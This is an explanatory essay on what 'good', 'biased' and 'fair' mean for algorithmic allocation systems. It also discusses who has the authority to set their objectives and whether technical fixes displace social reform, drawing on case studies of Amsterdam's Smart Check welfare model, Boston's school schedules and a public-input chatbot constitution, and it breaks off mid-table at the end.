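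In the book version of *Goodness and Advice*, Thomson argues instead that acts are good only in one way or another, such as being good for Smith. On her view, we ought above all to avoid injustice, which depends on people's rights as well as on how good or bad the act is for them. Suppose a new system would prevent five more evictions a year, but only by using medical records that tenants gave to a clinic in confidence. Thomson could agree that this would be good for the five families and still hold that the city ought not to use it. Moore could not have given that answer because, as Almotahari and Hosein point out, he held that being morally bound to do something is the same as its producing the most good in the universe. So although Moore's argument separates the score from goodness, he thought that duty follows automatically from goodness.

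### "Bias" and "fair"

Two words that developers and their critics often use about such systems have the same double life. To a statistician, an estimate is biased if it is wrong in one direction on average:

bias = average estimate − true value

In moral speech, bias means prejudice or unjustified favouritism. Moral and statistical bias can each occur without the other. If a programmer accidentally adds half a month to every family's predicted time without a home, the predictions acquire a statistical bias of half a month. The families' ranking stays the same, so no family has grounds for complaint. Statisticians sometimes introduce bias on purpose because it can make estimates vary less.

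Suppose the city's records count only nights in shelters, and families who recently moved to the country mostly crowd into relatives' flats instead. A model could predict shelter nights with no statistical bias for any group and still put these families at the bottom of the list, although they are as badly off as anyone. A developer could truthfully reply that the model was unbiased, but that would not answer the complaint that the list is unfair to these families.

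"Fair" can mislead in the same way. A fair coin lands heads half the time, and a fair lottery gives every ticket the same chance, but a landlord could use a fair lottery to choose which tenants to evict illegally. Computer scientists also call a system fair when some rate is equal across groups. Suppose a housing office writes to every family its model identifies as eligible for help, and the model misses 30 of every 100 eligible families in one district and 10 of every 100 in another. The office could equalise the rates by ignoring another 20 of every 100 eligible families in the second district. This would satisfy the definition without helping anyone in the first district.

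The proof that Abebe and colleagues cite means that a system often can't satisfy all the statistical definitions of fairness at once. A developer may therefore correctly call a system fair by one definition while a critic correctly calls it unfair by another, and neither has established whether it wrongs anyone. The statistics still matter, because a large gap in error rates may be the only sign outsiders have that an office is neglecting some of the people it serves. They then need to find out what caused the gap.

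### A knife or a judge?

One can accept Geach's test and still bring the technical and moral senses of "good" together. If standards of goodness depend on the kind of thing, some kinds may have moral standards built in. A knife is good if it cuts well, whoever is holding it, but a good judge has to hear both sides, ignore irrelevant facts about the defendant and give reasons. Someone who sent the right people to prison by instinct, without letting them speak, would not be a good judge. If a welfare system is like a judge, a system that treats applicants unjustly fails by the standards for welfare systems.

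Von Wright's account of the professions gives this some support. Society needs doctors to cure the sick, so a doctor's skill is ultimately measured by how well it serves that purpose, whereas skill at chess is not judged by any purpose outside the game. A model that wins a prediction contest is like the chess player. When a housing office uses the same model, we can judge it more as we would a doctor, by what it does for the people who come to the office.

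But knowing something's role doesn't always tell us which standards are right. Charles Pigden, in *Geach on 'Good'* (1990), proposes that a good X is, roughly, one that does well enough what people require an X to do. The requirements may be conventional, personal or moral. Philippa Foot had argued that the word "father" itself implies a requirement to care for one's children. Pigden replies that we translate the Latin *pater* as "father", although Roman law allowed fathers to execute their children or sell them into slavery. People within one society can also disagree about a role. Conservationists, commercial farmers and their neighbours, for example, may want different things from a good farmer. So somebody has to decide what to require of an allocation system and defend that decision, because the meaning of the words "allocation system" doesn't settle what a good one is.

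The answer also depends on how the city uses the system. Von Wright points out that a knife with a heavy handle may be good *as* a hammer without being a good hammer, because it isn't a hammer. Similarly, a score can do part of a caseworker's job well without being a caseworker. If the caseworker can question the score, listen to the family and depart from the ranking, the system is closer to a tool, and the standards for a judge apply to the caseworker. If the score decides the matter and nobody can hear an appeal, the city has replaced the judge with a tool. It is then reasonable to hold the whole arrangement to a judge's standards, which it will fail even if every prediction is right.

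### Whether anything is just plain good

Pigden is also one of Geach's main critics. He grants that "good" is often attributive, but not that it always is. In his example, a nuclear missile may be a very good missile, reliable and accurate, and many people would still call it bad, or even evil, without meaning that it is a bad missile or a bad weapon. Geach might say they mean a bad artefact, but "artefact" either sets no standard or sets one of efficiency, by which the missile is good. Pigden also cites *1066 and All That*, a 1930 parody of school history books, where readers easily understand that a Good King can be a Bad Man and that all sorts of events are Good Things.

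Pigden explains both uses of "good" in terms of meeting requirements. A good missile does what people require of missiles, while something that is plain good is the kind of thing that ought to exist. This makes technical and moral goodness less different than critics of plain goodness who follow Geach might suppose, but it doesn't justify inferring one from the other. The fact that a missile meets its designers' requirements perfectly is no reason to think it ought to exist. Pigden also believes that talk of plain moral goodness makes sense but that nothing has this property.

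Almotahari and Hosein defend Geach and Thomson with a new argument. If there were a property of being just plain good, we could think about it and express it by saying "Pleasure is good". We should then also be able to express it in phrases of the form "a good so-and-so", as we can with "famous". In their example, the tennis champion Roger Federer also plays chess as a hobby. You can call him a famous chess player, then add that chess isn't what made him famous. The remark is odd but makes sense, because he is famous anyway. But it makes no sense to say that someone is a good chess player but not good as a chess player. They conclude that there is no property of plain goodness.

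Pigden gives a possible reply when he says that we avoid calling the evil missile "a bad missile" because listeners would think we meant that it works badly. But Almotahari and Hosein's added clause is supposed to prevent that misunderstanding, and the sentence about chess still sounds contradictory. The more doubtful step in their argument is the assumption that a word with a plain meaning must be able to keep that meaning in front of a noun. "Famous" can, but one example doesn't show that "good" must too. Almotahari and Hosein also admit that they have no fully satisfying account of what people mean by sentences like "The situation in Benghazi was not good".

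Another part of their paper matters more for a city deciding whether to use a system. They allow, for the sake of argument, that an outcome can be better for people overall even if some lose by it, but they deny that this settles what anyone ought to do. Suppose you are in a boat with four starving people who will survive only if you give up your life to feed them. It might be better for the group if you did, but it doesn't follow that you must. So even if officials stopped using the word "good" and spoke only of months of housing, they would still need a further argument for what they ought to do.

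David Wiggins (2009), in *What is the Order Among the Varieties of Goodness?*, offers the most promising way to connect the different senses. He develops Aristotle's idea that different uses of a word can depend on one central case. For example, a diet is healthy because it produces health, and a complexion is healthy because it is a sign of health, but both uses depend on the central case of a healthy body. Following a suggestion of von Wright's, Wiggins takes the central case of goodness to be a being that fares well, and he thinks this explains instrumental, technical, medical and beneficial goodness fairly well.

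If that is right, the rows of the table describe connections that can link a model's accuracy to a family's life. These connections often fail, as they did for the families in the emptied buildings, but the meaning of "good" doesn't rule them out. They do have to be of the right sort. A system is not good for families merely because its data are about them, just as a professor of medicine is not healthy merely because he lectures on health. Wiggins also considers the good henchman, who serves an evil master with skill and devotion. He denies that this is like being good in a vocation, because the henchman's commitment is narrow, whereas someone with a true vocation is committed to human beings at large.

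Wiggins says that ethical goodness complicates the picture, and he abandons von Wright's account of good acts and intentions. His proposal therefore helps more when the moral question is whether a system benefits people than when the complaint is about how the city treated them. A family might fare better because a caseworker lied to get it to accept a place, but it would still be entitled to object to the lie.

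## The view that what matters is who chooses the objective

In the invented city, the official who secretly switched the ranking from evictions prevented to months without a home was wrong to do so, even if the new list was better, because the choice wasn't the official's to make. Some political philosophers and economists regard this as the central problem with algorithms that govern people. They think a well-chosen objective can still lack authority if whoever chose it had no right to.

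The argument begins with residents who are informed, honest and willing to listen, but who still disagree about whether a month of housing is worth more than half a prevented eviction. More data won't show that either side is mistaken. If an official sets λ at 0.7, residents who prefer 0.3 will ask who gave the official the right to choose. Showing that 0.7 is reasonable doesn't resolve their objection, since 0.3 may be reasonable too. Holding a vote would be a better response, though Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule satisfies every condition one might want.

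### The common good and total welfare

Economists' welfare formulas add up or compare the welfare of n people, and somebody has to decide who those people are. If the city wanted to do the most good with its rent money, it might send all of it to a much poorer country, but most residents would think it had misunderstood its job.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the common good in terms of what members of a community owe one another. By contrast, total welfare and the rule that puts the worst-off first are agent-neutral standards, which give everyone the same aim whatever their ties to other people. Taken strictly, the worst-off rule could require a parent to harm their own child if this slightly improved the life of the worst-off person in the world. The common good includes courts, public schools and clean air. It is broader than what economists call public goods, which nobody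 can be prevented from enjoying and which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. For example, a university can turn applicants away and still be part of the common good.

The two ideas differ even if the sum includes only residents. Suppose the city could abolish hearings in its eviction court, let a model decide the cases, and use the savings to house 20 more families. Total welfare might rise. But residents provide fair hearings for one another as fellow citizens, so even those who will never face eviction have a stake in the hearings. Residents might still decide to abolish them, but they would need to discuss what they owe one another as well as how many families the money would house.

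Philosophers in this tradition also care about motives. They imagine a "private society", in which judges and legislators do their jobs adequately but only for the salary, and nobody cares about the courts or the laws for anyone else's sake. They think such a society has a moral defect even if everything runs well. By the same reasoning, residents who left housing policy entirely to a perfect optimiser and stopped thinking about it would be failing one another, however well housed they were. A utilitarian can partly accommodate this view. John Stuart Mill, for example, wanted citizens to take an active interest in public affairs because he thought this led to the best results overall.

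Appealing to the common good doesn't end the disagreement, because residents also dispute which interests they have in common. But it does imply that the residents should settle it.

### Ends, procedures and authority

*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) develops this into a test for algorithmic power. Lazar, a political philosopher, starts from three values: people's freedom from wrongful interference, their standing as equals, and their ability to shape the terms of their shared life. If A has power over B, C and D, all three values are at risk. A might wrongly interfere with the others, A ranks above them, and A rather than the group decides how they live. Showing that A's power brings more benefit than harm doesn't remove these objections, because A could do a great deal of good and still be an unaccountable ruler.

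Lazar therefore asks what the power is for, how its holder uses it, and who holds it. In the invented city, the first question is whether preventing evictions is a justified end. The second is about procedure, such as whether officials follow published rules, give reasons and hear appeals. Procedures make good decisions more likely, but Lazar also values them because they give people some power over those who hold power over them. Tenants who can force the housing office to follow its own rules are less subordinate to it. The third question is whether the people in charge have the right to be in charge. Lazar calls this "authority" and reserves "legitimacy" for procedure, while most political philosophers use "legitimacy" for the right to govern.

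Lazar argues that governing well and by fair procedures is not enough to give someone the right to govern. His example is the Oversight Board that Facebook set up to review its decisions about users' posts. The board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but it exists because the company decided to create it. Lazar thinks authority over a community has to come from that community through democratic procedures. He allows exceptions for grave emergencies, but thinks that in ordinary cases a ruler should have this authority as well as govern well and follow fair procedures, if the burden of doing so is reasonable.

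He makes the same criticism of companies that "align" language models with human values. Training a chatbot to refuse to explain how to make a bomb may serve a justified end. But the company has also decided, usually alone and out of public view, what its users may do with the chatbot, and better training can't give it the right to decide that.

Lazar uses a thought experiment to show that authority matters even where nobody issues orders. In Pre-Emptopolis, people spend most of their lives in a virtual world whose software makes forbidden acts impossible. Nobody can steal or hit anyone, so there are no laws or punishments. Theories that treat authority as the right to coerce people, or as the source of a duty to obey, would not apply here. But the inhabitants could still ask what gives the designers the right to decide which acts are possible. A tenant whom a model never puts on the list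 is in a similar position, having received no order to disobey.

Lazar doesn't want to abolish algorithmic power. He thinks people gain too much from algorithmic systems to give them up, and that somebody has to use the power these systems create to stop the strong from preying on the weak.

### Engineers and owners

Developers often deny making political decisions. Green (2018), in *Data Science as Political Action*, answers them with the political scientist Harold Lasswell's definition of politics as "who gets what, when, how". By this definition, developers are political actors if their systems influence who gets a job offer or where police patrol. When critics said that a model that classifies crimes as gang-related could harm minority communities, one of its senior authors replied, "It's basic research." Green thinks such neutrality favours existing arrangements, because developers who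 accept an institution's definition of its problem help it carry on as before.

Green doubts that codes of ethics are an adequate remedy. They rarely include a means of enforcement, and in one small experiment, showing software engineers their profession's code did not change their behaviour. The codes also rely on phrases such as "contribute to society", which people with opposing politics could accept. Green wants data scientists to argue openly about their political aims and to work with communities as partners.

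Green is right that choosing an objective is political, but this doesn't show that data scientists should choose it according to their own politics. An engineer who builds an admirable theory of justice into a city's housing model has the same problem of authority as the official who switched the ranking. Green's call for partnership partly answers this objection. He also says that data scientists needn't share one political vision, which makes it more important that somebody else can overrule them.

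Maximilian Kasy is more concerned with the owners of AI systems than with their engineers. In *The Means of Prediction* (2025), he argues that the people who control the data, computing power, expertise and energy an AI system needs are the ones who can choose its objective, and that they will probably choose one that suits them, such as advertising revenue. A more capable system would only serve that objective better, so Kasy wants the people affected to have a say in choosing the objective.

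The economist Glen Weyl gives a more practical reason to involve the public. Formal models have to leave things out, and *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (Weyl 2019) argues that experts tend to leave out whatever people like themselves don't experience. The planners of Brasília designed a capital that looked impressive from above but turned out to be congested, yet empty at street level. Weyl thinks that if the public judges only the final results, a disaster has to happen before anyone corrects the model. Unlike Lazar's argument, this one depends on experts continuing to make such mistakes.

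### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had strong reasons to be careful when it began in 2019 to design a model to check welfare applications. The public learned that year that the national government had used an algorithm to profile parents for childcare-benefit fraud. The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

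Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the city's next step, a model called Smart Check that would flag suspicious welfare applications for investigation. Normally a caseworker reads each application and does this, and investigators can then demand bank records and make unannounced home visits. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. With Smart Check, the city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought it could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

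The developers chose a type of model whose workings officials could inspect. It used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality, age or postcode. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

Officials then had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original model on four possible measures:

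| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants who were flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treats non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures and Dutch applicants worse on the second. The city chose the third, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is the product of the first two:

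share flagged wrongly = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong

The city flagged 53.0% of non-Dutch applicants, and 33.3% of those flags were wrong, so it wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants. To lower this to the Dutch figure of 13.7% without changing how often its flags were wrong, the city would have to flag about 41% of non-Dutch applicants. It would still flag them more often than Dutch applicants, and a flag on a Dutch applicant would still be more likely to be wrong. When the officials chose a measure, they therefore also decided which group's complaint to address.

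The city ran the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. Caseworkers, by contrast, had wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

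The developers corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and they did the reverse among cases that had not. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But full-time parents, whom the original model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people, did worse afterwards.

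In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and Lighthouse Reports found that it was barely better at picking out the right ones. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

The city's project overview on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. According to it, the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The pilot could not establish whether the model was an improvement, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening and nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

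In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that it would have been very difficult to justify a model with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the model as out of use but still states that it treats groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff do.

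### A better model or a different decision

Some of what went wrong in Amsterdam came from how the model was specified. Its training data came from people whom caseworkers already suspected, so more than half of the cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare applicants and recipients. A model trained on such data can easily overestimate how often cases deserve investigation. The city also admitted that its staff had used subjective judgement to decide which cases to label as worthy of investigation. Raising the 0.56 threshold would have reduced the number of people flagged, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

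Other complaints were about who had the authority to decide. In the autumn of 2021, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives. After three meetings the city had cut the number of variables and removed age, but the committee still opposed the project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It also called the model disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and told the elected city council about the pilot only in the month it planned to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

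Each kind of fault could have occurred without the other. If the pilot had gone perfectly, with fewer investigations and no measurable bias, the Participation Council could still have objected to the city profiling people who ask for help. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, doubted that it was legitimate to judge people's future behaviour from data about the past. If the Council had instead welcomed the model, the pilot would still have wrongly flagged just as many women.

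Groot Wassink stopped the pilot because of its results, so the city never had to answer the objection that it shouldn't have been running one. IJmker says that the city's many protocols obscured questions such as "What do we think is justified?". openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city's later advice to its staff, praise the Participation Council's "valuable input on the design and use" of the model. They add that the city eventually discontinued the model, but similarly omit that the council had asked it to do so.

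In the city's defence, Groot Wassink answered to an elected council, unlike the directors of a technology company. The city also had less freedom than its critics implied. A spokesperson told the journalists that the national welfare system "obliges municipalities to punish", so the national government set part of the objective. The charge that the officials acted without authority is therefore weaker than the charge that they followed poor procedures by telling elected members late and treating a request to stop as advice on design. The case also complicates Kasy's argument, because the model belonged to a public body with no shareholders to satisfy, yet the people it would screen still had no say in whether it was built.

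### Boston's school start times

Boston's dispute involved a better algorithm and a more receptive public. The city's school district spent heavily on buses and could save money by staggering start times. If three schools each need ten buses and all start at 8:30, the district needs 30 buses. If they start an hour apart, the same ten may be enough for all three.

In 2017 Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of MIT built an algorithm for the district, which they describe in *Optimizing Schools' Start Time and Bus Routes* (2019). It estimated bus costs under different schedules and searched for schedules that did well on several aims at once. The district wanted to save money, let teenagers start later because early starts deprive them of sleep, and get young children home before late afternoon. The proposed schedule would have reduced the share of high-school students starting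 before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. The Boston School Committee unanimously approved the reform in December 2017.

Families then saw that most schools would have to change their hours, and that some elementary schools would start at 7:15 and finish in the early afternoon. Parents protested at public meetings that they would have to rearrange their jobs and find several hours of childcare. Civil-rights groups objected that low-paid parents would find this hardest, since they often can't choose their shifts. The superintendent withdrew the schedule before the end of the month.

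The early finishes show that the objective was badly specified. A school that closes in the early afternoon meets the aim of getting young children home by 4:00, but many parents wanted their children to finish when somebody could look after them. Parents also cared more about how much the changes disrupted each family than the plan had allowed for. The researchers could have added both concerns to the objective and run the search again.

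The problem of authority here differed from the one in Amsterdam. The district had surveyed families about their priorities, and the proper body had voted. But parents who supported later starts for teenagers hadn't thereby consented to a 7:15 start for their own six-year-olds. They could only judge the priorities properly once they knew what they would have to give up, and by then the committee had voted. Under a better procedure, parents would have seen several schedules, with the savings and the changes for each school, before anyone chose one.

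### Public input to a chatbot's principles

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements about how it should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution" and trained a model on it. The constitution overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own principles. The model did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on the company's principles, and showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes.

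The organisers sorted participants into two groups by their patterns of voting and favoured statements that both supported. Roughly, they multiplied the share of each group that agreed:

score = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2

Suppose group 1 contains 80% of the participants. If 90% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 agree with a statement, it has 80% support overall and a score of 0.36. A statement that 70% of each group supports has less support overall but a higher score, 0.49. The organisers chose this scoring rule, which protects the smaller group from being outvoted. Many people would think that fair, but a simple majority rule would have produced a different constitution from the same participants' votes.

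The exercise shows that a company can turn public input into a working model without making it less capable. By Lazar's standards, it does less to give the model's rules authority, because about 1,000 Americans can't authorise rules for users in other countries and Anthropic kept the right to decide how to use the results. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on access for disabled people, to the constitution of its commercial models.

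### Captured, unjust and expensive procedures

People who turn up to public meetings may not represent everyone affected. Joi Ito, who then directed the MIT Media Lab, argued in *Wired* in 2018 that Boston's old schedule had favoured schools with whiter and wealthier pupils, and that the new one would have spread convenient times more evenly. If he was right, the protests preserved an unfair arrangement. This doesn't make the protesters' complaints false, and the civil-rights groups were hardly defending privilege. But the families who would have gained from the change had less reason to attend, because they had no convenient times to lose.

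A representative vote can also go badly for a minority. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which people who don't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when the researchers rewarded them for accurate estimates. A city-wide referendum on Smart Check might therefore have approved it partly because most voters misunderstood how recipients felt. Lazar says authority comes from the community subject to the power. In Amsterdam, that community could be all taxpayers and voters, or the roughly 35,000 people on welfare, and the two groups might well have decided differently.

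Proper authorisation doesn't guarantee a just result. SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, had its own legislation. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) describes how a court in The Hague ruled in February 2020 that this legislation didn't strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and the right to privacy. If all that matters is who chooses the objective, it is hard to explain why the court was right to intervene. Lazar can explain it because he treats authority as only one of three standards.

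Participation also takes time and money. According to Amsterdam's guidelines, a citizen panel demands a substantial commitment from everyone involved and reaches only a small group. Officials may look for an easier option. Wagemakers and Hielkema (2022), in *Rekenkamer kritisch*, report that the city's audit office found officials strikingly often consulting organisations instead of residents. In January 2024, the city council repealed the rules that had set up the Participation Council, after an evaluation found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check. Until a new system was ready, the city planned to consult organisations that represent welfare recipients.

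In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that many decisions about AI don't need the special justification that we demand of governments, and that legislatures, agencies and courts already govern much of the rest. He adds that participation uses resources, which can cause injustice because people with spare time and confidence are the most likely to take part, and that the public can overlook moral problems just as experts can. Someone who agrees with Himmelreich can still want elected governments to regulate AI.

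His first point works better for a music recommender than for a welfare office, which can search an applicant's finances and cut off their income. His second applies well to Amsterdam. The city needed no new forum, because officials could have asked the elected council to vote on whether to profile welfare applicants before they spent years building the model. This might not have satisfied the Participation Council's members, since the vote could have gone against them, but they would have had a decision to challenge and elected representatives to hold responsible for it.

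## The dispute over whether technical projects displace social reform

Some people object that technical projects like Amsterdam's Smart Check take attention, money or support away from reforms that would do more good, and so can do harm even if they work. Others would regret Smart Check only because its model failed.

### Solutionism

The writer Evgeny Morozov made this complaint in his book *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), excerpted in Policy Options. He criticizes "solutionism", a word he took from architecture and urban planning, for treating complicated social situations as if they were neatly defined problems with computable answers.

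Morozov also has an objection unrelated to displacement. He thinks solutionists often attack things that are not problems, since inefficiency and ambiguity can be useful. Ambiguity was useful to the invented council, which could agree to help "the families in greatest need" but could not agree on a value for λ.

Morozov's argument about displacement starts from online university courses. Start-ups such as Coursera were offering courses to hundreds of thousands of students, who marked one another's work. Adam Falk, the president of Williams College, objected that the best predictor of intellectual success at Williams was how much personal contact students had with their professors. Morozov accepts that both kinds of education could flourish in an ideal world, but he argues that real administrators are short of money and will tend to choose whatever produces the most graduates per dollar. Quick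 fixes can therefore "easily undermine support for more ambitious" reforms.

Morozov admits that he sounds like a conservative. The social theorist Albert Hirschman sorted conservative objections to reform into three types: that a reform will make the problem worse, that it will achieve nothing, and that it will endanger something people have already won. Morozov uses all three, but says he wants different responses to social problems rather than no response. The displacement argument is closest to the third type, except that it concerns a reform nobody has won yet. That makes it harder to prove, because we can't point to anything that disappeared.

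In their December 2018 essay *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Powles and Nissenbaum apply a similar argument to research on biased algorithms. They argue that bias is a social problem, and that treating it as a computational one hides its causes. They also think a successful fix can do harm. If a facial recognition system works badly on women of colour, adding more of their faces to the training data can improve it, but this also makes the system better at tracking them. Their most urgent objection is that the debate over bias is a diversion. A company that admits its system is biased and promises to improve it makes a "strategic concession", because people then argue about how to improve the system and stop asking "Should we be building these systems at all?"

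Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, explain how well-meaning researchers can fail to ask whether a model is needed at all. A researcher who wants to make a bail algorithm fair starts with the model, and may then widen the analysis to include the data, the judge who reads the score and the court. Every version of the analysis still includes the model, so the researcher never compares it with having no model. Selbst and colleagues call this the solutionism trap. They think the danger is greatest where people still disagree about what fairness requires, because code fixes one definition, and where the situation is too complex to model. They advise researchers to compare a proposed bail score with policies that would make it unnecessary, such as releasing most people charged with non-violent crimes.

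This claim is more modest than Morozov's. It implies that computer scientists overlook some alternatives, but a group campaigning for bail reform can still pursue them. The researchers' oversight would displace those alternatives only if it affected what legislators, funders or voters do.

### Green's greedy algorithm

In his 2019 paper *"Good" isn't good enough*, Green accuses computer scientists of following a "greedy algorithm" approach to social change. A greedy algorithm builds a solution one step at a time, always taking the step with the largest immediate benefit. The invented city used one when it sorted the families by v and gave places to the top 100. This worked perfectly because the value of one family's place didn't depend on who got the others. In more complex problems, a greedy algorithm can stop at a local optimum, a solution that no single step can improve even though much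 better ones exist.

Suppose the city starts with 250 evictions a year. Each year it can either improve its list or work on a three-year programme to build cheap homes. The building programme makes things worse at first, because the city has to clear some old flats and spend money that would have gone to rent support.

| Year | Evictions if the city improves the list | Evictions if the city builds |
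|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 260 |
| 2 | 204 | 230 |
| 3 | 202 | 150 |
| Each later year | 202 | 150 |

A greedy city improves the list in the first year, because that leads to 210 evictions and starting to build would lead to 260. In the second year, starting to build would still mean more evictions that year, so the city improves the list again. It ends up at 202 evictions a year, and any further step would make the next year worse. A city that builds from the start ends up at 150 a year, and by the end of the fourth year it has had 790 evictions in total, compared with 818 in the greedy city.

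But the greedy city's choice has some merit. If the city builds instead, 50 more families lose their homes in the first year, and the council might abandon the programme before anyone moves in. If abandoning it would return the city to 250 evictions a year, building is better in the long run only if the chance of finishing is above 48%. Green accepts that greedy methods can be useful for simple problems, but he objects that data scientists use one on complex political problems without checking options further from the status quo.

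The comparison also assumes that the city must choose between improving the list and building housing. If one analyst can improve the list while the housing department builds, the city should do both. Green needs to show that taking the small step makes the large one less likely before the greedy algorithm analogy can support an argument about displacement.

Green uses a distinction from the social philosopher André Gorz. A "reformist reform" accepts what is practicable within the existing system. A "non-reformist reform" starts from what people need and asks what would have to change to provide it. Both can be small, but they lead to different kinds of change. Green thinks data scientists propose almost only reformist reforms, and that these can make an unjust system look more legitimate. Officials can also take credit for a technical reform while blocking a larger one.

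Small steps can also make later ones harder. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish path dependency, in which past decisions make some future choices harder, from lock-in, in which they rule out alternatives. One expert they interviewed said that some recycling companies buy an AI system if it will pay for itself in about two years, which is a greedy rule in the algorithmic sense. Another worried that AI would keep oil and gas companies competitive for longer. Schön and colleagues interviewed only six people and use the interviews as illustrations, which can show how lock-in might happen but not how often it does.

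Green doesn't want data scientists to give up. In the LPE Project's *Algorithmic Imaginaries*, he calls the choice between incremental and radical reform a false dichotomy, because reaching a distant goal requires intermediate stages. He has since drawn up a procedure in which a data science team diagnoses the problem and develops strategies for reform before looking for a role for data science. If the invented city followed it, officials would consider building homes before anyone wrote a formula for v.

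### An agenda with markets built in

Green complained that computer scientists leave "social good" undefined, but he made one exception for Mechanism Design for Social Good, a research initiative whose stated aim was to improve access to opportunity, especially for people who had historically had little of it. Rediet Abebe and Kira Goldner set out the initiative's agenda in 2018.

Reiber (2026), in *Working towards a dialectical understanding of the political ideology within technological projects*, examines the values that agenda promotes, the constraints it accepts and the action it recommends. He finds that it promotes access, efficiency and opportunity. Its projects include a text-message service that connects farmers with buyers, methods for reducing discrimination in online labour markets, and better rules for housing waiting lists. All of these take markets as given. The agenda treats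 housing as something people buy and sell, and its discussion of poor countries omits colonialism. It recommends designing new technology, which Reiber contrasts with structural change and collective action.

Green and Reiber could both be right, because a group can define its aim clearly and still consider only one way of pursuing it. But Reiber goes too far when he infers that mechanism designers assume people compete rather than cooperate from the fact that they design rules for self-interested users. The economists who redesigned Boston's school admissions needed a procedure that would still work if some parents were selfish, and they could want that without believing all parents were. The procedure protects honest families like Ana's.

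Reiber also says he is not evaluating how the plan works out in practice. He therefore identifies what the agenda leaves out, but does not show whether the omission did any harm. Economists who study waiting lists don't necessarily make it harder for historians to study colonialism, or for tenants to organise.

### What displacement would look like

Crowding out is the difference between two outcomes. If R(1) is the support, money or attention that a reform gets when the technical project goes ahead, and R(0) is what it would have got without the project, then:

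crowding out = R(0) − R(1)

As with the two outcomes for each family, nobody can observe both numbers. Using the amount the reform got before the project in place of R(0) can give the wrong answer. Suppose the city spent $2 million on building homes the year before it introduced its list and $1.5 million the year after. The list appears to have cost the building programme $500,000. But over the same period, a similar city without a list cut its spending from $2 million to $1.4 million because property taxes fell everywhere. If the first city would otherwise have made the same cut, the list took no money from the building programme and may even have saved it $100,000.

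By the same reasoning, a reform that was never going to happen was not displaced. Critics sometimes compare a modest technical project with an excellent policy that no government was considering. The comparison may be a good argument for the policy, but it isn't evidence that the project hindered it. Green recognises the need to show that an alternative was attainable. When he argues against risk scores for bail, he cites a 2018 poll in which 46% of American voters supported ending cash bail and 24% opposed it. The poll suggests that the reform had a chance, but it doesn't show whether the scores reduced that chance.

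The size of the reduction matters too. Suppose a rent reform would prevent 100 evictions a year, and the list lowers its chance of passing from 40% to 25%. The reform would then prevent 15 fewer evictions a year in expectation, while the list itself prevents 40. Counting only evictions, the list would have to lower the chance of reform by more than 40 percentage points to do more harm than good. A critic could reply that the reform would also bring lower rents and more security to people who were never at risk of eviction. That would increase the harm of displacing it, but the critic would still have to show that the chance of reform fell.

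Displacement could happen in at least four ways, and each needs its own evidence:

| How it could happen | Example in the invented city | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention moves | The council spends its housing meetings discussing the list | Rent reform gets less time, news coverage or research than in similar places without a list |
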